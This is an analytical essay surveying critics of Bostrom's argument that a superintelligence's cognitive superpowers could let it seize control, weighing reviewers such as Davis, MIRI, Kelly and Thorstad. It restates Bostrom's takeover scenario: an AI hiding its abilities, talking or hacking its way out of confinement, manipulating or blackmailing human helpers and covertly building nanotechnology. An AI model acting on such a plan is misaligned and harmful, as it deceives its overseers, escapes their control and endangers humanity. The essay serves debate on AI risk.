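# Critics of the claim that superior cognitive abilities would let an AI take control

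## The six cognitive superpowers and how they are meant to add up to control

Cognitive superpowers are skills at strategically important tasks, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, that far exceed those of the rest of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would greatly outperform the best human minds in virtually every field. He thought such a machine, a superintelligence, could probably take control of the world if it set out to, and he listed six superpowers to explain how.

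Bostrom's critics include academic reviewers, economists and writers on technology. Many of them grant that machines may come to think better than people, but dispute conversion, the step from thinking better to being able to control people, resources and events. In their view, Bostrom treats intelligence as a power in itself and overlooks what a thinker needs besides thought, such as equipment, money and other people's cooperation. Bostrom's argument is still in use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper on arms races between states, cites him and warns that a superintelligence outside human control might end up ruling the states that raced to build it.

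### Six tasks in place of an IQ score

Bostrom arrived at his list after rejecting IQ as a measure of an AI's abilities. He points out that IQ scores are informative about people because we know how they correlate with other achievements. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in demanding jobs. But if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, Bostrom says, we would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since a collection of special-purpose programs could be superhumanly good at test questions and useless at everything else.

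This concession is larger than it looks, because the leading advocate of the takeover argument is agreeing with his critics that we cannot infer anything about a system's power from its intelligence score alone, however high. He therefore considered tasks that would matter in a struggle for control and asked what a system would gain by excelling at each.

| Superpower | Skills behind it | What it would obtain for an AI |
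| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Ever higher intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modeling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Human helpers, release by its keepers, changes of course by states and organizations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, escape from confinement, control of infrastructure and military robots |
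| Technology research | Designing and modeling advanced technology, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology | Military force, surveillance, automated space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

Defining superpowers this way partly assumes the step from cognitive ability to control. A system with the strategizing superpower can overcome intelligent opposition more or less by definition, because overcoming opposition is part of the task. This leaves open whether better thinking alone could ever give a system that superpower.

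Bostrom credits an AI with a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if its abilities there substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the AI with its strategic rivals, the people it tries to influence, and computer security experts, respectively. Readers often leave out this distinction. For example, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), applies the civilization-wide test to all six superpowers.

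The standard excludes many impressive systems. In an endnote, Bostrom says that a specialized AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would lack the economic productivity superpower, because the rest of the world economy is about four orders of magnitude larger. A system that did better research than any single laboratory would fall short for the same reason. Bostrom also notes that, under this standard, at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, although he allows a looser usage in which two AIs can both have it relative to humanity.

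### From one superpower to the rest

An AI need not start with all six superpowers. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route to the others, since a system good enough at improving minds can build itself any skill it lacks, including the social skills that people do not expect of computers. Strategizing could also lead to the others, since a system with that superpower might maneuver itself into a position where human programmers choose to work on making it smarter.

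Bostrom is less sure that an AI with some of the abilities must have the others. He says it is unclear whether a machine could have some of the superpowers and lack the rest for long. A large enough collective of human-like digital minds, for instance, might outproduce the whole economy and still plan no better than people do. He also imagines an engineering AI that invents superb molecular machines but has no other talents. He then doubts this example, because to get anything built, the AI would have to interpret requests, deal with unexpected faults and procure materials. His doubt suggests that real skill at technology brings other skills with it, as his argument requires, but even a highly skilled AI could not procure materials if nobody supplied them.

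His takeover scenario has four phases. First, scientists build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence, and do most of the early work themselves. Second, the AI becomes better at AI design than they are, which sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability driven by AI improving AI. The system acquires all six superpowers during this phase. Third, it prepares in secret by hiding its abilities, talking or hacking its way out of confinement, and gathering money, computers and human helpers. Fourth, once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps by attacking humanity with weapons it has secretly developed and deployed.

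To show how software might act on the physical world, Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. An AI learns to predict protein folding well enough to design DNA that codes for proteins with chosen functions. It emails the sequences to laboratories that synthesize DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that accepts instructions, possibly as sound from a speaker, and this machine builds better ones until the AI has advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom thinks only the first and last steps require a superpower, and that human-level cunning is enough for the rest. He concludes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", because one easily influenced accomplice would probably be enough for it to complete the covert phase.

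Bostrom qualifies this story in another endnote. He writes that a superintelligence working in biotechnology or nanotechnology would excel at design and modeling, but that where these cannot replace physical experiments, its advantage may depend on its access to laboratory equipment. The DNA scenario depends on design and modeling replacing experiments, which the endnote leaves open, because the AI has to get a working machine out of somebody's beaker without a long run of failures first.

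Elsewhere in the chapter he treats nature as easier to overcome than rivals. In his view, a patient, well-coordinated agent with no rivals could eventually acquire nearly any technology without being superintelligent. Present-day humanity could do so if it were united and careful, and he suggests that people with stone axes and fire may have had the necessary abilities twenty thousand years ago. On this view, physical obstacles mostly cause delay, which matters because of competitors.

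This is why Bostrom cares so much about the speed of the intelligence explosion. Suppose a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI mainly drives its own improvement, and three more after that. A project with a six-month lead would then have a strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the nine-month mark. Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The arithmetic correctly shows a lead in intelligence, but it is a further assumption that this would bring a lead in control.

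### The argument step by step

Bostrom does not number the steps of his case. Set out in order, they come to this:

1. Humans dominate other species because their cognition is slightly better.
2. Machine cognition can exceed human cognition by far more than that.
3. Strength in one cognitive area yields strength in the others.
4. These strengths can overcome human resistance and physical limits.
5. So the holder of these strengths can take control.

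For premise 1, he points to spaceflight, hydrogen bombs and factory farms, and to an estimate that people appropriate 24 percent of what the planet's ecosystems produce. He qualifies the word "dominate", noting that ants outweigh humans several times over and that estimates of the human share of ecosystem production range from 3 percent to more than 50, depending on definitions. He describes the mechanism as cultural, since better brains let people pass on more of what they know and knowledge accumulates over generations.

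Premise 2 rests on the advantages of digital hardware and on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom suggests comparing the gap between a superintelligent AI and a human to the gap between an average person and a beetle or a worm. He thinks the gap between an average person and a scientific genius is far too small to convey the difference.

The conclusion depends more on premise 4, the conversion premise, than on any other. Premise 1 supports premise 4 only by analogy. People gained their position over other animals across many thousands of years, against species that could not organize a defense, while an AI would have to gain its position over people, who can organize one.

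Some defenders think that Bostrom assumes more than he needs to. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, reduces the case to two claims in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018): an AI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would enable it to take over. He then argues that a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, might be enough for a machine that is otherwise quite ordinary. If he is right, the argument doesn't need premise 3 and can use a weaker premise 2. To show how little intellect a catastrophe requires, Sotala gives the example of a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal, who could start a world war without any superhuman ability. The example supports his point, but it also helps the critics, because that person's power comes from holding an office.

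### Ability and motive

The five steps don't address what an AI would want. Bostrom asks his readers to set motive aside for the chapter, and ends it by reminding them that "could" is different from "would". In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), a diagram from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Gregor Betz also separates ability from motive. He maps the book's central argument as a network of claims, in which three premises support the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably take over. One, labeled "Superpower", is that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, people included, under its control. The other two concern goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that superintelligent systems with very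 different final goals would all be likely to seek resources.

The map does not connect the premises about goals to the premise about power. Critics can therefore refute "Superpower" without discussing whether intelligent machines would be kind, and persuading us that they would be kind does not refute it. The premise would matter even if every AI did as it was told, since Bostrom expects that the project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Betz wrote "cognitive and physical means", and the critics say nobody has shown that an AI would have the physical means.

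Later writers make much the same division between how powerful AI could become and what it would do with that power. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) rests its analysis on two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the great power of intelligent agency as background before turning to objectives. The split also appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found 14 arguments from 12 speakers in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity, and separately 6 arguments from 4 speakers in which the gap in intelligence is enough to make AI uncontrollable.

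Luuk (2026), a critic, gives the most detailed breakdown in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, which divides a fast takeover into six links: (1) a superintelligent agent exists; (2) it either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it; (3) if it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly; (4) it quickly turns the knowledge into control; (5) this knowledge and control together amount to catastrophic ability; and (6) the agent misuses that ability. Only the last link is about goals. Luuk challenges the third and fourth, which make up most of premise 4, arguing that experiments cannot be rushed and that an agent can act only through the permissions and tools it has. The target is narrower than Bostrom's claim, since "fast" here means minutes to a couple of weeks, and Luuk concedes that the obstacles are weaker where everything the agent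 needs is digital.

Bostrom never presented the case as proven. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes in the preface, though he thinks the existing alternatives are substantially worse. He calls the details of his takeover scenarios unknowable and offers them as illustrations, reasoning that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. He also limits his general conclusion to cases where the AI has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures beforehand.

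### Where the critics aim

Critics dispute different premises. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, disputes the step from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion. He denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. Researchers who study cultural evolution dispute premise 1, crediting human dominance more to accumulated culture than to individual brains. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, and François Chollet, an AI researcher, reject the picture of intelligence behind premises 2 and 3. They also dispute premise 4, arguing that thought has to wait for experiments. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker reject premise 4 too, which they regard as a belief in magic. Economists focus on the physical half of premise 4, arguing that scarce inputs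 limit what abundant thinking can produce. Other critics dispute the human half, arguing that power comes from resources and institutions, which a newcomer has to get from the people who already have them.

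## What academic reviewers of Superintelligence objected to

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He called the opening chapters, on possible routes to superhuman intelligence, the best survey of the material he had seen, but found serious flaws in most of the rest. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he attributes four assumptions to Bostrom: that intelligence is a single, potentially infinite quantity; that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power; that enough intelligence amounts to near omnipotence; and that it is fairly easy to make machines intelligent but very hard to make them ethical.

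The fullest reply to Davis's review is *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founding Yudkowsky led. MIRI considers the review one of the more substantive critiques of its core assumptions, but objects that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made.

### The elephant and the mouse

Davis disputes Bostrom's premise that slightly better brains gave humans their dominance, pointing out that brains had grown far more in size and complexity before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom also says that a superintelligence would compare to us as a person compares to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

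MIRI replies partly by questioning the word "intelligence". It is willing to use the word for whatever kind of power does not depend on an agent's physical strength or the details of its surroundings. More intelligence then means more power by definition, and MIRI itself calls the claim trivial on this reading. But no definition can tell us whether a machine that excels at programming and physics has intelligence in this sense.

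MIRI also argues that the elephant is a poor guide to how far AI could surpass human intelligence. An AI could run much faster than a brain, copy itself and edit its own software. Evolution would have had trouble producing such advantages, so we can infer little about their effects from their absence in nature. This is a good reason not to judge AI by differences between mammals, but it is a weaker answer to Davis, who was willing to imagine a very large gap in intelligence and wanted to know how much power it would give an AI.

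MIRI then says that the link between intelligence and power is not the central issue, and proposes five other questions. These are whether the first superintelligence will come from self-improving systems, how far a skill such as programming will drive its own improvement, whether the gains will accelerate, whether they will spread to other abilities, and how fast. All five are about how an AI's abilities would grow. Even if Bostrom is right about all of them, an AI could still face the obstacles Davis had in mind.

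### What speed can buy

Bostrom thinks that a machine with human-level intelligence would become superintelligent if it were just made faster and bigger. Davis answers that "all that running faster does is to save you time." If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, but it takes ten times as long.

This is true of a machine working alone on a fixed problem, but in a contest the slower side can't take as long as it needs. MIRI says the ability to save time is exactly what worries Bostrom. It imagines a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is that they interpret sensory information and assess hypotheses a million times faster. The million-fold figure comes from a note in Bostrom's book that compares the speed of light with the speed of nerve signals, and transistor frequencies with the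 rate at which neurons fire. MIRI calculates that these scientists would make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

MIRI's arithmetic is correct. At a million times human speed, an hour allows 114 years of thinking, a day allows a little over 2,700 years, and three months allow 250,000 years. But MIRI counts these years of thinking as years of progress. The scientists in its example interpret evidence a million times faster than we do, but nothing in the example lets them collect it faster. After three months, they would have had 250,000 years to think about everything already known, plus three months of new results. Bostrom's note also covers only what physics permits, which may be far beyond what anyone can build.

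MIRI concedes part of this in a note. If a breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, MIRI says, the resources needed to build one might limit the AI more than its thinking speed did, and people would find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a ten-year construction project would last ten million years of subjective time. MIRI holds that we can't rule out such obstacles and shouldn't gamble on them. How much the concession weakens Bostrom's argument depends on how many of the steps to control are like building an accelerator rather than writing a program.

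Defenders' examples of the value of faster thinking tend to include other advantages. MIRI imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and suggests that this person could dominate in wealth and power. The traveler arrives with finished equipment, which the AI scientists would still have to obtain. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a company whose employees drink a potion that lets them do the same work ten times faster. The post's author thinks the company would take over the world unless a rival got the potion. But this potion speeds up physical work as well as thinking. If it sped up only thinking, the company's machines and deliveries would run at their old pace.

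### Eight billion opponents

Davis says there seems to be "essentially no limit" to what Bostrom's superintelligence could do. On his reading of the book, it could easily defeat all eight billion of us, even if we worked together to avoid slavery or extinction. He finds this belief clearest in the benefits Bostrom expects if all goes well, such as an end to wars and almost no risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

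MIRI denies that Bostrom believes in omnipotence. It argues that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though our power is limited in important ways, and that an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over us. The passage that Davis quotes supports MIRI and shows that he overstates the claim, because Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could counter "most such hazards" or at least stop them from threatening our survival. But Bostrom does claim that an AI could have a decisive advantage over humanity, so Davis still deserves an explanation of how it would defeat eight billion people who resisted it.

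The forum post criticizes Davis for never saying why Bostrom is wrong on this point, and suggests as a reason that no government or corporation has managed to take over the entire world. Bostrom's answer is that human organizations become less efficient as they grow, because their members have interests of their own and secrets leak, whereas the parts of an AI need not have different goals. This may explain how an AI could grow larger than any company without these internal problems, but not how it would deal with everyone outside it.

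Davis treats physical power as something people can withhold. He recommends using conventional programs whose behavior we understand very well to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and giving any machine with a tendency toward self-preservation an off switch it cannot block. The forum author replies that an AI could behave well until the world's infrastructure depended on it so heavily that nobody would consider switching it off. This is a reasonable worry, but it rather supports Davis's view, since the AI in this scenario has power because people gave it power.

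Davis also discusses social manipulation, one of Bostrom's six superpowers. He says a master manipulator would need to understand what people consider moral, because seeming completely amoral would put it at a great disadvantage in dealing with them. He doesn't deny that an AI could be a master manipulator, but he argues that such an AI would be easy to make safe, since he can't see the technical difficulty in getting a machine to follow a morality it already understands. He suggests picking some admirable people, now dead, and telling the AI to do nothing that they would have mostly seriously disapproved of. MIRI answers that an AI could understand our morality without adopting it, just as we can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. Human con artists seem to support MIRI's answer, since they understand other people's morality without following it. If MIRI is right,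 understanding morality would make an AI with bad goals more dangerous, because it would be better at manipulating people.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Davis's complaint about a single quantity concerns the equation that Bostrom uses for an intelligence explosion:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Davis accepts that processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but says we don't know how they relate to intelligence. He thinks that without a single scale of intelligence, Bostrom has much less reason to expect AI to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in saying that Einstein and the village idiot are very close in intelligence compared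 with a man and a mouse. Davis agrees, but says AI developers could still take a long time to get from the village idiot to Einstein, because we know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the mental processes that everyone shares.

MIRI says the single scale is a simplification Bostrom doesn't need. Bostrom calls his equations "intended for illustration only" and notes that one could instead represent a system's abilities as a profile with many dimensions. MIRI prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't mention intelligence. Chalmers supposes that we can build systems that program better than we do, that these can build still better programmers, and that programming ability tends to rise together with various reasoning abilities. If so, those reasoning abilities should explode too, unless something prevents it. The forum author concedes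 that multidimensional models would have made Bostrom's chapter stronger, but still expects a fast explosion unless every ability relevant to self-improvement runs into an obstacle.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, because intelligence has many parts. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes him as saying that intelligence is just our name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it." In Chalmers's version of the argument, programming could be that place, but only if better programming improves the other skills. MIRI lists whether it does among its open questions.

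In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most thorough case against measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they argue that any way of weighing them against each other is arbitrary. They say that anyone can build a model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but that an equally plausible model will give it a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, and they expect such uneven machines to be much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything.

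They also show that Bostrom relies on the scale more than his remarks about IQ suggest. He describes an AI that reaches parity with a human, then with the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally goes far beyond it. Parity is hard to define without some common measure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition makes every ability relative to an environment, which conflicts with MIRI's idea of a power that doesn't depend on an agent's surroundings. They note that people can achieve almost nothing in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and that it would be unfair to judge a language model by its performance on a server in a desert with no power. An AI that excels at the tasks we set it might be much less capable in an environment where people have stopped cooperating.

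Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper draws on Howard Gardner, the psychologist who proposed the disputed theory that people have several separate intelligences. Most psychometricians, who design and study mental tests, still regard intelligence as a single capacity, according to *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024), a page on Multiple Intelligences Oasis, a website devoted to Gardner's theory. MIRI accepts that many human mental abilities correlate with one easily measured number, but sees no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for AI.

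Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion, if right, limits critics of AI as well as enthusiasts. They say that a bizarre mistake on one task does not show that a system lacks outstanding abilities elsewhere. They also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to become humanlike before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard. A takeover might not require an AI that is good at everything, and the discovery that intelligence has many dimensions does not affect Sotala's argument that a few crucial capabilities could be enough. The objection most weakens the third premise of Bostrom's case, that strength in one cognitive area yields strength in the others.

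### Reviewers who let the list stand

Davis was unusual among the book's academic reviewers in attacking the step from intelligence to power. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, largely accepted Bostrom's case in his review for *Futures*. He thought Bostrom had shown that the risk deserved serious research, but that his arguments for a rapid intelligence explosion and takeover hardly settled the issue. The doubts Brundage passes on are mostly about how fast an AI could improve, and he does not discuss the six superpowers. Grace, for example, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their large brains.

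In *Minds and Machines*, the philosopher Paul Thorn summarizes the chapters on decisive strategic advantage and superpowers without objecting to them. His one quibble is that Bostrom underestimates how hard it is to tell an AI what should count as evidence. He warns that a superintelligence with good goals could still be dangerous if it were radically deluded about the world. Thorn treats this as an additional risk, but it could equally count against a takeover, since an AI with badly mistaken beliefs would plan poorly.

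Ben Goertzel's *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a long review in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, concedes more to Bostrom than the other reviews do. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, agrees that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like the gap between Einstein and a mouse than between Einstein and the village idiot. He expects AI to go from human-level to superhuman in years rather than decades. He objects that "level of intelligence" is ill-defined and that some kinds of intelligence may be very bad at achieving some kinds of goals, but his main disagreement is about what an AI would want. He also accuses Bostrom of repeatedly sliding from "possible" to "likely" when discussing doom.

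Goertzel proposes an "AGI Nanny", an advanced AI that would protect humanity by policing dangerous technologies. His proposal depends on the AI getting much of the power that Davis doubts it could get. But Goertzel says he would be far more shocked if someone produced a molecular assembler next year than if someone produced a human-level AI, because an assembler would probably need advances in hardware, which people tend to notice. This helps the critics, because in Bostrom's takeover scenario the AI develops its nanotechnology in secret.

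In *Machine Smart* (2015), a review for the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Dan Gordon reports Bostrom's claim that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and rapidly consolidate its power, but he doesn't discuss the superpowers that are supposed to make this possible. He doubts that anyone knew how to get from the software of the day to general intelligence. He cites IBM's Watson, which had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions but still needed endless retraining for each new subject. Language models have since overcome much of this objection, which did not concern what a machine could do once it was intelligent.

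### Thorstad and the first superpower

More recent academic criticism concentrates on intelligence amplification, the superpower that is supposed to let an AI obtain the rest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he argues that Bostrom and Chalmers have not shown that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

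If the effort an AI puts into improving itself is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, Bostrom's equation gives a growth rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom knows that real systems would run into physical limits before then. Thorstad objects that we need strong evidence to expect anything like this growth to continue for long. He cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people in 2026.

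He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress also runs into physical limits, as it has with computer chips, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. And a single slow component can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, speeding up the rest will never make the program more than ten times faster.

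Thorstad adds that more computing power has not brought proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. The chess result is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it sounds, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Bostrom's strategizing superpower is about winning against opponents.

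Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that the positive case is weak. Chalmers supports the idea that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. This is a single example from the earliest days of the field, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad considers Bostrom's other reasons either modest, such as the gains from giving an AI more to read, or restatements of the hope that one clever insight will be enough. In an earlier version of the paper,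 Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is closer to what his arguments establish.

The main reply is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson. It offers a mathematical model of the conditions for very fast growth, but also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider easier to support and nearly as worrying. Thorstad objects to this kind of retreat. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he says that "weak" versions give up both accelerating growth and machines orders of magnitude beyond us, and that this is "an entirely different claim". He is right, but the weaker claim may be enough to show that AI could take control, whether or not it describes a "singularity".

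Thorstad also says in the interview that the vagueness of "intelligence" does not remove the worry. We could take a hundred tests of reasoning and ask what would happen if machines came to score far above us on all of them. He credits the point to Chalmers. It is a fair answer to Davis's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity, but high test scores would not settle whether the machines could gain power.

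A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper objected to treating extra computing power as extra researchers, because identical AIs would share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with the example of Ava, a talented engineer. A laboratory could either copy her or hire other people. New hires would get worse on average as the laboratory worked through a limited pool of talent, while each new Ava would be as good as the last and could retrain. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

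Other recent work suggests that Thorstad's obstacles can be real without making AI progress slow. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last, provided enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds strong formal support for the view that systems trained only on their own output get worse rather than improving explosively. It adds that these results don't limit what AI could achieve through more modest self-improvement under human direction, which is arguably how the leading laboratories already work. One reader raised a similar objection to *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper against Bostrom's treatment of recalcitrance, replying that a limit on self-improvement is not reassuring if it lies far above the human level.

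Thorstad connects growth to power near the end of his paper. If there is no intelligence explosion, he says, rivals have more time to compete, humanity has more time to react, and we have less reason to credit an AI with Bostrom's superpowers. Those who still predict a catastrophe must then show how lesser abilities would cause one. Carlsmith, for instance, relies on hacking, money, social influence, coordination and access to weapons, but Thorstad thinks nobody has explained in enough detail how these would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. He notes that even someone who fired every existing nuclear weapon in an attempt to kill everyone would probably fail. That example is better evidence that humanity is hard to destroy than that control is hard to take, because anyone who wanted to rule the world would have good reason not to destroy it.

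## Kelly and Chollet: thought depends on experiments, tools and culture

When MIRI admitted that an AI might have to wait for a particle accelerator, it conceded a point that Kevin Kelly had made in 2008. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, that readers need not worry about the singularity, a predicted moment when machines smarter than people start to make progress too fast for us to follow. He sees nothing in the universe or in our minds to prevent us from building a machine as smart as we are, and thinks we could probably build a smarter one, perhaps long before 2045. But he expects "not much" to happen the day after it appears.

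Kelly quotes an early version of the DNA story that Bostrom later borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which the AI has its nanodevice within days. Kelly says people who believe this are confusing intelligence with work. He finds the same confusion in an essay from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which said that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. He calls this attitude thinkism, the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress.

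Kelly argues that much of what the AI would need to know is still undiscovered. In his view, even a very intelligent reader could not work out from the scientific literature how a cell ages, or go from old fission experiments to working fusion in a day. Scientists need new data. An experiment on cells takes days, months or years because cells metabolize slowly, and thinking faster would not shorten it. In particle physics, the obstacle is equipment. Kelly claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

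Kelly expects that we will simulate whole cells and that this will help researchers choose the most promising experiments. But in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he says that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Researchers also have to check a model against its real subject, so they still have to wait for physical experiments to run.

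This is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Kelly's. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that leave out almost everything about the Moon. A simplified model is good enough if the missing details don't affect the answer, but in biology nobody knows beforehand which details matter. AI programs have since learned to predict the shapes of proteins, which is part of what the DNA story requires, but they learned from shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

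### Five heresies and a center fielder

In the 2017 essay, Kelly offers five "heresies" to counter the assumptions he finds behind talk of a takeover. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argues that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds, that cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

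*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a short reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true. A machine doesn't have to think like us or without limit to outperform us. The reply answers the claim that intelligence has many dimensions with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league center fielder is better than the reply's author at all of them. A commenter objected that we know what skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. The lack of a list makes it harder to tell when a machine has passed us, but a machine could still do so.

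CITP expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension after another. It does not dispute Kelly's fifth heresy, the only one of the five that is directly about converting intelligence into results. Kelly says progress takes experiments, prototypes, failures and data as well as intelligence, and an AI without them "can have thoughts but not results." He thinks this applies even to inventing a better mind. A machine trying to do that would need trial and error as much as a biologist does, and he sees no evidence that merely thinking about intelligence has ever produced more of it. AI research is unusual, though, because most of its experiments are computer programs, which need chips and electricity but don't have to wait for cells to grow.

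Kelly ends by saying that he could be wrong. He considers an AI singularity highly unlikely but not impossible, and compares it to an asteroid strike, which justifies some precautions but shouldn't govern our plans for everything else. He also supports work on giving AI systems values that match ours. He therefore disagrees with people who fear a takeover about how likely it is, but agrees that somebody should prepare for it.

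### How far better thinking can speed up experiments

In *Think Twice* (2013), the futurist Michael Anissimov replies to Kelly's first essay. He accepts that science needs experiments, but asks how much data a given thinker needs to reach a given conclusion and whether experiments can go faster than they do now.

On the amount of data, Anissimov argues that people have often had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Einstein developed special relativity while working as a patent clerk. These cases refute Kelly's claim that smarter physicists with no new collider would learn nothing, since existing results may be enough for some new discoveries, though the cases don't show how many. Anissimov also mentions the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about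 30 bronze gears from around 100 BC that nobody matched for some 1,400 years. He admits that what was missing may have been a large and stable enough civilization.

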